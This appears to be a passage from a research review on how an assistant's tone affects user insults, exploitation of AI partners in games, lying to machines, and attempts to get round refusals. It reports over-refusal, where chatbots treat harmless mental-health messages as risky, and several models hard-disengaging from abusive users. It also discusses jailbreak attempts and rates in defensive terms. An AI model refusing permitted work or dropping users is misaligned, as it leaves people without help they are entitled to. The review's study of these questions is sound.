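People are also less polite to machines from the start. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher for politeness and formality than messages to language-model assistants. A brief message isn't necessarily hostile, though, since someone who types "refund status" is treating the assistant like a search box. Together, these studies suggest that users pick up some of an assistant's verbal habits, but nobody has shown that they pick up its kindness or coldness, or that this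 changes how often they insult it.

### Which traits have been tested, and how well

No published experiment appears to have varied warmth, formality or coldness alone and counted insults. Warmth varied in both of Brendel's comparisons, but the chatbots also differed in their use of blame and orders in one, and of a name, a face and emojis in the other. The plain chatbot in the 2023 study is the closest to a cold assistant, but it also differed from the other chatbot in how humanlike it was. Formality has not been tested even in combination with other features. The only evidence on whether, for example, a bank's official wording provokes customers comes from the reactance experiments, which concern commands.

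Such tests need many participants because few users are abusive. Suppose 10% of users insult a faulty chatbot and a warmer tone would cut this to 5%. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, an experiment needs about 430 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 100 per version, about what the 2023 study had, the chance is roughly one in four. If only 2% of users insult an assistant that mostly works, detecting a fall to 1% takes about 2,300 people per version. The randomised test on Agnes AI was large enough for that, but the laboratory experiments described here were all far too small.

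It is hard to know how often people abuse conversational agents in everyday use. Siegel quotes Brahnam's estimate that between 10% and 50% of interactions are abusive. That range is so wide that the rate must depend heavily on the system and on what counts as abuse. By contrast, *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) reports that people doing tasks with an assistant were mostly neutral in tone and only rarely impolite.

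Using paid participants probably lowers the rate further. Derner and colleagues paid people about $12 an hour through Prolific, a website that supplies research participants, and admitted only those with an approval rate of at least 85%. Someone who needs good ratings to get more work has a reason not to swear at a researcher's chatbot. Participants in the tyre-change experiment were unpaid, which avoided this problem, but they were recruited through personal networks and social media, so some may have known the researchers.

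Short sessions are another weakness. In the chat logs that Zeng and colleagues analysed, insults built up during conversations, so a five-minute experiment may end before many users lose patience. Jailbreak prompts were concentrated in the opening message, before the assistant had said anything. An experiment that annoys people halfway through a booking therefore imitates how insults develop but provides very little evidence about jailbreak attempts.

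*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* suggests that researchers would fail to avoid the cost of these experiments by having language models play the users. Its simulated users were polite in every exchange, across all scenarios.

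## Experiments on exploiting and cheating an artificial partner

The closest laboratory equivalent to lying to a refund bot is a game or task in which people earn more money by taking advantage of a machine. Most of these experiments compare machines with humans, and few vary a machine's manner. They therefore mainly show how much people hold back from taking advantage of machines in general, and provide some evidence on whether humanlike features make people hold back more.

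### Greed and caution in the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time, without talking, whether to cooperate or defect. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, used these payoffs, with each point worth two cents:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | You get 70, partner gets 70 | You get 0, partner gets 100 |
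| **You defect** | You get 100, partner gets 0 | You get 30, partner gets 30 |

You earn more by defecting whatever your partner does. If they cooperate, you get 100 points instead of 70, and if they defect, you get 30 instead of 0. But if both players defect for this reason, they get 30 each instead of the 70 they would have got by cooperating.

Researchers ask players to predict what their partner will do so they can tell why a player defects. A player who expects the partner to defect is protecting themselves from ending up with nothing, while one who expects cooperation is exploiting the partner, gaining 30 points and making the partner lose 70. Only exploitation resembles manipulating an assistant, because a user who tricks a helpful assistant isn't defending themselves against it.

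Players might adjust their predictions to excuse a choice they have already made, so Karpus and colleagues asked some people for the prediction first and others for the choice first. The order did not affect how often people cooperated.

### How people treated a cooperative machine

Karpus and colleagues ran nine experiments with almost 2,000 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They told each participant whether the partner was an anonymous person or an AI. The AI sent no messages and had no personality. A program picked its moves at random, cooperating as often as human players had in the same position.

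| Game | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity game, final choice | 43% | 22% |

The trust game gives the clearest result. The first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player can then give each player 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. The second player already knows that the partner has cooperated, so fear of being exploited can't explain a selfish choice. Two-thirds of people took the 100 points when their partner was an AI, compared with a quarter when it was a person. Participants had expected the AI to be about as cooperative as a human.

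The stag hunt tested whether people enjoy beating machines. Defecting against a cooperative partner in that game puts you ahead of them but earns you 50 points instead of 100. Few people defected, and the small difference in how often they did so against human and AI partners could be due to chance. This suggests that people in the other games were probably trying to earn more money.

The results for the prisoner's dilemma and chicken (a similar game in which both players do worst if both defect) are less certain. The researchers used one-sided tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction. Under the more common two-sided test, both gaps fall just short of significance, with p-values of about 0.055 and 0.051. The trust-game gap is easily significant under either test, and it persisted in a follow-up where the AI's winnings went to the institution it represented.

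In the reciprocity game, a partner who cooperates does so purely out of kindness, taking a risk for the player's benefit with no prospect of extra gain. At the final choice, 78% of players exploited a kind AI and 57% exploited a kind person. Those who exploited the AI felt much less guilty than those who exploited a person.

The rate at which players exploited human partners is a rough guide to how much a humanlike persona could reduce exploitation. Even if people treated an assistant exactly as they treat a stranger, more than half of the players in this game would still have exploited it.

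### Japan, and a partner that can talk

People in some countries feel more guilt towards machines than people in others. In mid-2021, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the earlier American participants (*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, 2025). Among Japanese second players in the trust game, 56% cooperated with an AI and 66% with a person, a gap that chance could explain. In the prisoner's dilemma, 42% of the Japanese participants cooperated with an AI and 41% with a person.

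Japanese participants who exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, on a scale from 0 to 6, while Americans rated theirs at 0.7. The Japanese sample was too small to rule out a modest gap between human and AI partners, but in the trust game the gap was reliably smaller than in the United States. A review of 50 studies suggests that people in Japan see robots less positively than people in several Western countries do, which casts doubt on the popular explanation that the difference comes from the Buddhist and animist idea that objects can have souls. Whatever the cause, a persona designed to make users feel guilty may have less effect where users already feel guilty about exploiting an AI.

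The partners in these games were silent, so the experiments did not test the effect of an assistant's tone. Yasseri and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment on a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, until participants learned that their partners were bots. This suggests that knowing a partner is a bot can be enough to undo the benefit of its good behaviour.

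Conversation may overcome the effect of knowing that a partner is artificial. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Each game had an 80% chance of continuing after every round, so games averaged five rounds. Without any chat, people cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds. A single conversation before the game raised this to 84%, and talking before every round raised it to 85%. With the same opportunities to talk, people cooperated about eight percentage points less often with another person than with the AI, although the difference was only borderline significant.

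These participants had a selfish reason to cooperate. Defecting against a cooperative partner immediately earned them 7 extra points, but if the partner then stopped cooperating, they earned 13 fewer points in every later round. They could expect four more rounds, so defecting was not worth it, and GPT-5.2 punished defection for longer than human players did. By contrast, a user who gets a forbidden recipe out of an assistant can close the window before the assistant has a chance to respond.

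In the chats, people discussed payoffs and credibility more with GPT-5.2 than with another person, to whom they sent short messages. When they could talk only before the game, one in five of their statements set out an explicit rule for how they would play. They nearly always kept their promises to cooperate but carried out only about half of their threats to punish a defection, so some of the threats were probably bluffs. The experiment varied when people could talk and to whom, but not how warm or stern the chatbot was, so it can't show whether tone changes the mix of promises and threats.

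### Gender labels and expectations

In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2024), 402 participants played the prisoner's dilemma with partners labelled as humans or AI bots, and as female, male, non-binary or not identifying with a gender. Participants cooperated with partners labelled human 52% of the time and with those labelled AI 49% of the time, which is not a significant difference.

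People's motives for defecting differed between AI and human partners. In 40.6% of defections against an AI, people had expected it to cooperate and so were exploiting it, compared with 29.5% of defections against humans. Exploitation made up about 21% of all choices with AI partners and 14% with human partners.

The gender labels had larger effects on cooperation. The first two columns below give the published results for human and AI partners combined, and the last two are calculated from the published percentages.

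| Partner's label | Cooperated | Defections meant to exploit | Expected partner to cooperate | Exploited, among those who expected cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 58.6% | 48.6% | 73% | 28% |
| Male | 39.7% | 18.4% | 40% | 28% |
| Non-binary | 50.0% | 44.8% | 66% | 34% |
| No gender | 48.6% | 36.7% | 61% | 31% |

Bazazi and colleagues conclude that people tend to exploit female-labelled AI and distrust male-labelled AI. The first half of that conclusion needs qualifying because, as the last column shows, people who expected a partner to cooperate exploited "female" and "male" partners equally often. They made more exploitative choices against "female" partners because they expected far more of those partners to cooperate. The same expectation led them to cooperate with "female" partners more often. The published percentages don't allow the same calculation for AI partners alone.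 However, the motive to exploit was most common among defections against "female" AI.

Warmth might work similarly. If a friendly assistant leads users to expect that it will go along with them, more of them may treat it well and more may try to take advantage of it, even if no user has become less scrupulous. An experiment that recorded only average cooperation would not detect the increase in attempts to exploit the assistant.

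### Lying to a machine for money

Lying about a result is cheating, unlike defecting in a game, which the rules allow. In *Honesty in the Digital Age*, Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018) asked people to flip a coin ten times at home and report the results, and paid them two Swiss francs (about $2) for each success. Nobody could check an individual's report, but honest reports would average about 50% successes, so a higher average shows how much a group lied.

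| Participants reported to | Successes reported | Failed flips reported as successes (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| A person, by voice call | 53.8% | 8% |
| A person, by text chat | 55.9% | 12% |
| An automated system with a recorded human voice | 60.1% | 20% |
| An online form | 61.7% | 23% |

Participants reported nine or ten successes more than three times as often with a machine as with a person, according to the University of Michigan School of Information. Honest coin flipping produces such results only about 1% of the time.

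People lied to the automated system about as much as to a silent form, even though it used recordings of the experimenters' own voices, so a human voice was evidently not enough to make them more honest. But the data date from 2013 and 2014, and the system only prompted people to report their results. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how people treat a modern assistant that responds to what each user tells it.

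In a second experiment, new participants first reported a round of coin flips under identical conditions, then chose between an online form and a call for the next round. About half chose each. Participants were about four percentage points more likely to choose the form for each extra success they had reported in the first round. A company that offers both a chatbot and a telephone line might therefore find more dishonest customers using the chatbot, whatever its tone.

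### Guilt, judgement and the servant role

Researchers disagree about why people cheat machines more, and the reason affects which tone might help. In *AI increases unethical consumer behavior due to reduced anticipatory guilt*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) report four studies in which people were more inclined to behave unethically towards AI and robots than towards human staff because they expected to feel less guilty. Humanlike features reduced the unethical behaviour. This seems to conflict with the coin experiment, but a recorded voice may do less than other humanlike features to suggest that a machine has feelings.

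Kim and colleagues also tested whether the agents' perceived warmth explained why people treated machines and humans differently, and ruled it out. This is a reason not to assume that a friendly tone works the same way as humanlike features. But people might still treat two machines differently if one seemed warmer than the other.

Espartel, Rohden and Araújo argue in *No one is watching* (2026) that people are more willing to take advantage of an AI than of an employee because they feel less judged, not because they feel less guilty. They asked 128 people to imagine that a shop's system had mistakenly given them an extra £200 off a computer. People's intention to keep the money averaged 5.41 out of 7 when an AI served them and 4.74 when an employee did. Worry about making a bad impression on the agent statistically accounted for the difference.

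In a pilot study, 94 people guessed how much a traveller called Sam would claim for lost luggage worth £500. The average guess was £807 if an AI handled the claim and £726 if a human did. The difference only just reached statistical significance, and the participants were responding to stories and had no money to gain.

Another study of the computer scenario, with 241 people, reports an average of 6.56 on a seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of 2.53. No set of answers between 1 and 7 could produce both numbers, so the size of the reported effect is unreliable until the researchers explain or correct the figures.

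Their last experiment bears on whether a stern assistant could shame people into honesty. Some of the 196 participants first wrote about a time when they had worried about someone's opinion of them. The exercise did not restore the feeling of being judged when they dealt with an AI. If people doubt that a machine can think badly of them, a disapproving tone may not embarrass them either. But the experiment did not test a stern reply, which is very different from a writing exercise.

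The role an AI plays is closer to a persona. *Unethical Consumer Behavior Following Artificial Intelligence Agent Encounters*, which Espartel and colleagues attribute to Lei and colleagues (2025), compared AI agents in a "servant" role with agents in a "partner" role. Across a field study and four scenario experiments, the paper found that people behaved more unethically towards servants because they more readily excused such behaviour to themselves in advance.

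An assistant can be warm as a servant ("I'm here to do whatever you need") or as a partner ("Let's work out what went wrong"). The finding and the abuse of the apologetic chatbot in the tyre-change experiment both suggest that a warm persona should not be submissive.

### Sympathy for a humanlike chatbot

Humanlike features can also make people kinder, at least when kindness requires little of them. In *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), 244 people labelled 20 images with a chatbot that was right about the first 12 and wrong about the last 8. The chatbot, which combined fixed scripts with OpenAI's GPT-4, then apologised and blamed dust, poor cooling and long working hours.

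The researchers randomly varied three features: the chatbot's identity ("Jamie" with a human silhouette, or "AI-Bot-002" with a robot picture), whether it expressed emotion, and whether it used emojis. Each humanlike feature led people to write more comforting messages. Only emotional language directly increased their stated willingness to help the chatbot, for example by correcting a wrong label. Average willingness was 4.11 out of 5 with emotional language and 3.76 without it.

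The emotional chatbot expressed sadness, self-blame and helplessness, much like the apologetic chatbot in the tyre-change experiment. Some people may respond to this manner with comfort and others with contempt. None of Li and colleagues' participants could gain anything by mistreating Jamie, and someone who comforts a chatbot after a mistake might still lie to it for £200.

### From a game to a jailbreak

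A false refund claim is much like these experiments, since the customer can gain money with little skill and perhaps only one lie. A jailbreaker also wants something and probably feels no more guilt than the people who took an AI's points. Jailbreakers may feel even less, because a jailbreak takes nothing from the assistant, while the trust-game player leaves the AI with nothing. Any harm falls on other people, whom the jailbreaker may never meet.

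The exploitation rates in these experiments, such as the two-thirds of Americans who took an AI's points, are almost useless for estimating the attempt rate, a, on a real system. In the trust game, everyone who moved second after their partner cooperated had a chance to exploit that partner, but many users of an assistant never want anything its rules forbid. Defecting was also allowed and carried no penalty outside the game, while a jailbreaker may lose their account.

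Jailbreaking an assistant can also take more skill than exploiting a partner in these experiments. A player exploits a cooperative partner by pressing a button, which always works, so the success per attempt in the breach formula, s, is 1. A jailbreak can fail, and finding one that works may take technical knowledge or hours of trial and error. Some people who would take 100 points from a machine would not make that effort.

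Most of the games also end after one choice, and the coin-flippers reported each set of results once. Nobody refused the participants anything, so the experiments can't show how a refusal's tone affects whether people try again. They therefore reveal very little about n, the number of attempts per attacker. Anwar and Georgalos did study repeated choices, but their AI could punish a player in later rounds, which gave people a reason to behave well that a determined jailbreaker lacks.

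Some jailbreakers may also act out of curiosity, with no interest in money. The stag-hunt players would not give up 50 points to finish ahead of a machine, but for someone who treats a jailbreak as a puzzle, beating the machine is the reward. Making that person feel guiltier about exploiting the assistant might have little effect, because they may not think they are exploiting it.

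## Experiments on how an assistant answers abuse and refuses requests

An assistant's tone may matter most just after a user has insulted it or asked for something its rules forbid. Researchers have varied a chatbot's replies in both situations. One large experiment on abuse recorded what real users did next. When studying refusals, researchers have mostly asked people how annoyed they felt instead of observing whether they tried again.

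### Feelings after a reply to abuse

In *Empathy Is All You Need* (2020), Chin, Molefi and Yi assigned 98 people to one of three kinds of abuse: insults, threats or swearing. Each person then used three voice assistants in turn. One avoided the subject, one replied with empathy and one counterattacked. After each session, participants rated how guilty, angry and ashamed they felt. They felt less angry and more guilty with the empathetic assistant than with the other two.

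The researchers chose these emotions because earlier work suggested that they affect how aggressively people behave. The case for empathy therefore depends on two claims, that empathy changes how people feel and that those feelings make people less abusive. The experiment tested only the first. Counting later abuse would have meant little anyway, because the participants were told to be abusive. Each participant also used all three assistants, so the contrast was obvious, and some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

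An experiment on Reddit suggests that remorse in a conversation with a chatbot is a poor guide to how people behave afterwards. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) invited people to chat with a bot after moderators had removed their toxic comments, and 893 joined between August 2023 and April 2024. The bots ran on OpenAI's GPT models and told stories, appealed to community norms or encouraged self-reflection. About a fifth of participants reflected on their behaviour, and some expressed remorse. Over the following month, however, the people who had chatted with a bot did not become significantly less toxic than a control group. Their toxic comments were aimed at other people, not chatbots.

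Foote and colleagues found some hostility in 21% of the bot's conversations overall, but in as few as 11% with some approaches. The approaches differed in how the bot tried to persuade people, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of warmth. The researchers analysed the content of only 150 conversations across five approaches, so the rate for any one approach may rest on few cases.

*Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots* (Hemphill, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which bots replied to Reddit users who had insulted someone. The replies reduced the rate of later insults. Expressing appreciation worked best, and some strategies did not work. But the bots' accounts had ordinary usernames and a history of comments written by the research team, so many recipients probably took them for people. An assistant that users know is a machine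 may have less influence.

### What Alexa users did next

The best evidence on repeated abuse of a chatbot comes from Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents' Response Strategies against Offensive Users* (Li, Soylu and Manning, 2021) used a chatbot that Stanford University had entered in the Alexa Prize, a competition in which university teams test their bots on the public. Alexa users who said "let's chat" got one of the competing bots at random. Between May and August 2020, the researchers collected 13,276 conversations in which a user said something offensive.

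When the bot detected an offence, it used one strategy for the whole conversation. The researchers calculated the re-offence rate, the share of conversations in which the user was offensive again after the bot's first reply.

| Strategy | Example of the reply | Conversations | Re-offence rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | "I'd rather not talk about that." | 1,724 | 91.8% |
| Avoidance and a new topic | The same, then "So, who's your favorite musician?" | 1,759 | 46.6% |
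| Rebuke and a new topic | "That is a very suggestive thing to say", then the question | 1,859 | 47.1% |
| Empathy and a new topic | "If I could talk about it I would", then the question | 1,814 | 43.2% |
| Asking why | "Why did you say that?" | 1,755 | 95.2% |

Adding a new topic to a reply that avoided the abuse cut the re-offence rate by 45 percentage points. Making the reply empathetic as well cut it by another 3.4 points, while a rebuke made no detectable difference. Changing the subject therefore had about thirteen times the effect of adding empathy, the more effective of the two changes in tone.

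Even the 3.4-point difference is uncertain. A standard test on the published figures gives a p-value of about 0.04, which is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons the researchers made. They say they would need more data. Reliably detecting a difference of that size would take about 3,200 conversations per strategy, nearly twice as many as they had. The paper's estimates also look more precise than they are, because each "confidence interval" matches a single standard error. The usual 95% interval would be about twice as wide.

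Empathy did not delay further abuse either. Users who became abusive again did so after an average of 6.7 turns when the assistant replied with empathy, and 7.3 turns when it simply avoided the abuse and changed the subject.

The experiment compared a fairly narrow range of tones. The rebuke was mild, and the bot was never curt or insulting, partly because the competition's rules required the team to keep customers satisfied. The empathetic reply sympathised with the user's wish to discuss something inappropriate and ended "Sorry to disappoint", an odd form of warmth that few developers would copy. The team tested empathy and rebukes only in replies that also suggested a new topic, and tone might matter more in replies that don't.

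Using the person's name had a larger apparent effect than empathy. When the bot avoided the subject, used the user's name and offered a new topic, 40.6% of users re-offended. But the bot could do this only with users who had volunteered a name, who may have been friendlier from the start. Without a new topic, using the name did not help, and 93.8% re-offended.

The paper says that the bot chose randomly among several wordings for each strategy, but it does not explicitly say that the bot chose the strategy at random. The similar group sizes suggest that it did. The groups add up to 11,474 conversations, and the paper does not explain what happened to the other 1,802.

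### Whether the missing topic distorts the result

The 45-point gap is so large that it might be an artefact of how the researchers measured re-offending. Conversations were very short when the bot offered no new topic. After plain avoidance, users who re-offended did so 1.01 turns later on average, and other users' conversations ended after 1.08 turns. When the bot offered a new topic, those averages were 7.3 and 13.5 turns.

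Length alone can't explain the gap, even though a shorter conversation gives the user fewer chances to re-offend. Counting only the first turn after the bot's reply gives every user exactly one chance. Nearly all the re-offences after plain avoidance happened on that turn, so its rate is about 91%. With a new topic, the first-turn rate can't be higher than the 46.6% for the entire conversation, so the gap is still at least 44 points.

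The unexplained missing conversations could bias the result if the researchers left out users who hung up immediately. More people might hang up on a bot that offers no topic, and leaving them out would make plain avoidance look worse than it was. However, the avoidance group was only 135 conversations smaller than the largest group. Even if all 135 were users who left without offending again, its re-offence rate would fall from 91.8% to about 85%, still far above 47%.

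Changing the topic makes it easier for the user to say something harmless. A user who is asked about musicians can just name one, while a user who is told "I'd rather not talk about that" has to think of a subject, repeat themselves or leave. The lower re-offence rate may therefore only reflect that the bot gave users something else to say, so it doesn't show that they calmed down.

The scoring may also add a little to the gap. The team measured re-offending with a program that flagged any message containing an offensive phrase, and about one in six flagged messages were not really offensive. Someone who answered "Why did you say that?" by repeating their own words would count as re-offending. This could explain some of the 95% rate after that question, but not the 45-point difference between two replies that didn't ask for an explanation.

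The kind of offence counted also affects how the result applies to jailbreaking. More than half of the offensive messages were sexual, and the bot's detector looked for phrases such as "I want to talk about" followed by an offensive term, so many re-offenders were probably asking again for a conversation the bot had declined. That makes this study the closest of the abuse experiments to a count of repeated requests after a refusal, and it suggests that offering an alternative can halve them. But someone who wants working malware cares more about the request than someone who says something obscene to a smart speaker, and is unlikely to drop it because the assistant changes the subject to music.

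Changing the subject also lets abuse pass without comment. Li, Soylu and Manning warn that when a bot with a female voice does this, users may conclude that sexual remarks to women go unnoticed. A developer may reasonably choose to object to the remark even if users then re-offend slightly more often, and in this experiment the re-offence rate was barely higher after a rebuke.

### How people rate refusals

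Most experiments on refusals vary how much help the assistant offers along with how it sounds. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester et al., 2024), an early example, compared four ways for a language model to refuse a request, with one study on technical limitations and another on policy restrictions. Participants found a brief denial without a reason the most frustrating and the least useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked replies that diverted them to something else.

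Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, used a larger set of strategies. They showed 480 people a total of 3,840 exchanges with a chatbot and told them to imagine a harmless or harmful reason for each request. The chatbot used one of five strategies:

- a flat refusal, such as "I can't answer that";
- a refusal with a reason;
- a refusal with an offer of safer, related information;
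- partial compliance, a deliberately vague answer that never mentions refusing;
- a full answer.

People preferred full answers, whatever purpose they imagined. Flat refusals got the worst ratings, and vague answers lowered ratings less than half as much. Giving a reason worked slightly better than offering an alternative. The imagined purpose had little effect overall, but people imagining a harmful purpose reacted more negatively to refusals than people imagining a harmless one. The researchers couldn't confirm that participants stayed in role, and someone pretending to want a harmful answer has no real need for it.

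These results don't show that people dislike a cold tone, because the curt reply, "I can't answer that", was also the least informative. People may have disliked it because it didn't help them. A test of tone would change only the tone and keep the reason for refusing and the alternative offered the same.

Partial compliance also has an uncertain effect on security. An attacker who doesn't realise that the assistant is withholding something may leave with a useless answer, or may think they are making progress and ask for more detail. The follow-up requests would increase the number of attempts, n, even though the attacker was quite happy with the first reply.

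Explaining a refusal improves satisfaction less when refusals are common. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), Nahar, Lee and colleagues had 599 people rate a chatbot's replies to 18 questions, of which it refused none, two or four, depending on the group. With two refusals, a short explanation raised the average satisfaction rating of a refusal from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. With four, the rating rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that chance could explain. Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, although they rated the false answers less accurate than true ones.

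The chatbot in that study claimed to have too little information or conflicting information. It wasn't enforcing a rule, so people had no reason to think that arguing would get them an answer. If the pattern also holds for safety refusals, explanations would help least with the people who are refused most often. These include persistent attackers, but also nurses, novelists and security researchers whose ordinary work keeps triggering an assistant's filters.

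Cox and colleagues' experiment on lifestyle advice comes closer to isolating tone, because the chatbot recommended the same behaviour in every version. On a seven-point scale, the blunt version scored 2.45 for anger and the polite one 1.73. For the feeling that the chatbot threatened the user's freedom, the scores were 2.75 and 2.00. These differences are clear, but even the blunt version didn't make most people very angry. The blunt version also gave orders, which a cold refusal need not do.

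A third version of that chatbot seemed to let its disapproval slip out, then corrected itself and made a gentler suggestion. People found it more humanlike, but it angered them about as much as the blunt version, with a score of 2.39. A casual manner and soft wording didn't reduce anger once people could tell that the chatbot disapproved of their choice.

Formality has received less attention. Cox and colleagues cite research by Mott and colleagues, which found that people generally think robots should answer inappropriate requests with direct, formal replies rather than indirect, informal ones. The polite suggestions people like when choosing dinner may therefore seem evasive when they have asked for something they know is wrong. But these are preferences about what a robot should say, and they don't show how people would react to hearing it.

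### Disapproval in current refusals

Disapproval matters because many refusals now include it. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 language models and classified the 3,200 replies. The models fully refused in 77% of cases. Of those refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, which presents the request as wrong, 6% cited the model's own rules, and 23% gave no reason. No model softened its refusals with hedges.

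OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, but by early 2026 the figure was between 0% and 4%. Experiments that measured participants' reactions to "I'm sorry, but I can't" therefore tested a style that these companies have largely dropped. It isn't clear that dropping it has left users much less protected, since apologies in chat logs are associated with later hostility. That association may partly arise because an assistant has more to apologise for when a conversation is already going badly.

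Expressions of concern can also convey disapproval. When the researchers asked how to paralyse someone with a knife, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 apologised, refused, and urged the user to see a mental health professional if they were thinking of hurting others. A thriller writer could take this reply as an accusation, even though it would score as warm on a count of caring phrases. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that people who feel condemned may contest the refusal.

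In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), people who use chatbots for mental health support similarly described feeling frustrated, insulted and watched when a chatbot treated harmless messages as risky. One was discussing how alcohol affects people as they age, and the chatbot told them to speak to a doctor. Participants would have liked the chatbot to ask what they meant before refusing.

Acting on this preference creates a security risk, because an attacker can answer a clarifying question with a false story. The question also gives innocent users a way to get help without arguing, which could prevent some from looking for a jailbreak. The assistant can still ask, but it shouldn't use the answer as a reason to provide anything that would be dangerous if the user were lying.

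### Whether anyone counted further attempts

None of these experiments counted how often people tried to get around a refusal. Zheng and colleagues showed participants prepared replies to single requests, so nobody could respond. Nahar and colleagues also used prepared replies. In the advice experiment, the conversation ended when the chatbot gave its feedback. Wester and colleagues report people's perceptions of the denials. Li, Wang and colleagues studied the models' wording without any users, and they list users' attempts to negotiate the boundary as a subject for future research.

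Annoyance is a poor substitute for counting attempts because it could raise or lower their number. An annoyed user may argue, search for a jailbreak, or close the window. In Zheng and colleagues' study, flat refusals made people less willing to use the chatbot again. A would-be attacker who leaves makes no more attempts, though a developer would normally regard losing a user as a failure. Someone who finds the refusal pleasant might stay and ask again in a different way.

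A developer could run the missing experiment without much difficulty. When a user asks for something the rules forbid, the system could randomly choose a warm, formal or cold refusal, each with the same reason and alternative. The developer would then count how many users rephrase the request, add a false claim or paste in a jailbreak prompt, in that conversation and in new ones. The count would have to exclude users who were only rephrasing a harmless question. The Alexa study shows that a university team could collect thousands of suitable conversations in three months.

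### How assistants respond to repeated abuse

If a developer doesn't choose how an assistant answers abuse, the assistant's training determines the response. *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models as they stood in July 2026, with no system prompt from the researchers. The study used 448 five-turn conversations in English and Chinese. In the main set of 48 conversations per model, a scripted user asked for harmless help with coding, facts, planning or writing, then became frustrated, insulted the assistant, abused it personally and kept up the abuse.

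The researchers distinguished two ways of withdrawing. In a hard disengagement, the assistant says it won't continue and mentions no way to resume. In a soft withdrawal, it steps back but leaves the user a way to resume, for example by offering to help when the user is ready. Three other language models classified the replies, and human coders checked a large sample. The coders agreed with the models more closely on hard disengagement than on soft withdrawal. The table shows how the assistants replied to the final abusive message.

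| Model | Hard disengagement | Soft withdrawal | Said help was still available | Did some work on the task | Objected to the user's tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 25% | 31% | 13% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31% | 23% | 44% | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen3 Max | 27% | 35% | 50% | 33% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21% | 25% | 52% | 23% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 65% | 100% | 17% | 65% |
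| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 88% | 100% | 15% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 6% | 83% | 79% | 75% |
| Grok 4.5 | 0% | 29% | 100% | 92% | 75% |

Two models from the same company could behave very differently. GPT-5.5 usually objected to the abuse and carried on working, while GPT-5.6 Sol ended the exchange in almost a third of cases. A company that upgrades its helpline's model could therefore change how the helpline treats angry customers without meaning to. Claude Fable 5 always said it was still available but rarely did any of the task in the same reply.

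No model hard-disengaged in the first three turns, but hard disengagement appeared in 4 of 384 replies at the fourth turn and 62 of 384 at the fifth. On the tasks that both sets of conversations shared, it occurred in 11 of 96 conversations with an abusive user and 1 of 64 with a user who stayed frustrated without becoming personally insulting. The two scripts differed in several other ways, so the insults may not be the only reason for the difference.

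The study can't show which response works best, because the scripted user became more abusive whatever the assistant replied. The Alexa result gives some reason to prefer replies like those of GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5, which gave the user something to discuss besides the insult. Gemini's typical reply, "Understood. I will leave the conversation here", is closer to plain avoidance. However, the Alexa bot changed the subject, while GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5 continued with the user's original task. Continuing the task could remove the cause of the user's frustration, or it could teach them that abuse gets results.

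### Ending the conversation

An assistant can say it is leaving a conversation and then keep replying. In four of the conversations, a model disengaged at the fourth turn, and the researchers sent the final abusive message anyway. The model disengaged again in only one of them. In the other three, the user could reasonably conclude that the threat to leave was empty.

Developers can build an app to enforce the end of a conversation. According to Guey and colleagues, Anthropic announced in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 could end conversations in rare cases of abuse. Guey and colleagues studied only the text that models produced, so they did not observe whether an app closed a session or how users responded.

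Closing a conversation stops the user from sending more insults in it. A user who has lost their temper may then cool down, or may open a new conversation angrier than before. A developer could measure the effect on later abuse by comparing how often users are abusive in their next conversation after a closure and after a warning.

Ending the conversation can interrupt a jailbreak that depends on building up context over many messages. But unless the developer also limits the account, the attacker can start again, so this limits the attempts in one conversation but not the total number of attempts, n. A feature that responds to abuse will also miss attackers who stay polite. To stop them, the developer would have to end conversations over repeated forbidden requests, even polite ones.

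## What conversation logs show

Experiments on refusals have not counted how often people try again. Logs of real conversations can help because they include people who came with their own aims, some of whom were jailbreakers. But nobody assigned the assistants' tone at random, so a link between tone and users' behaviour can have several explanations.

Zeng and colleagues conducted the largest analysis, covering 777,453 English conversations with 25 language models from April to August 2023. Most came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people test and compare models. Its users probe models far more than customers using a bank's chatbot would, so the rates of hostility don't carry over to ordinary products, though patterns within the data are more likely to.

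### Two detectors that rarely agree

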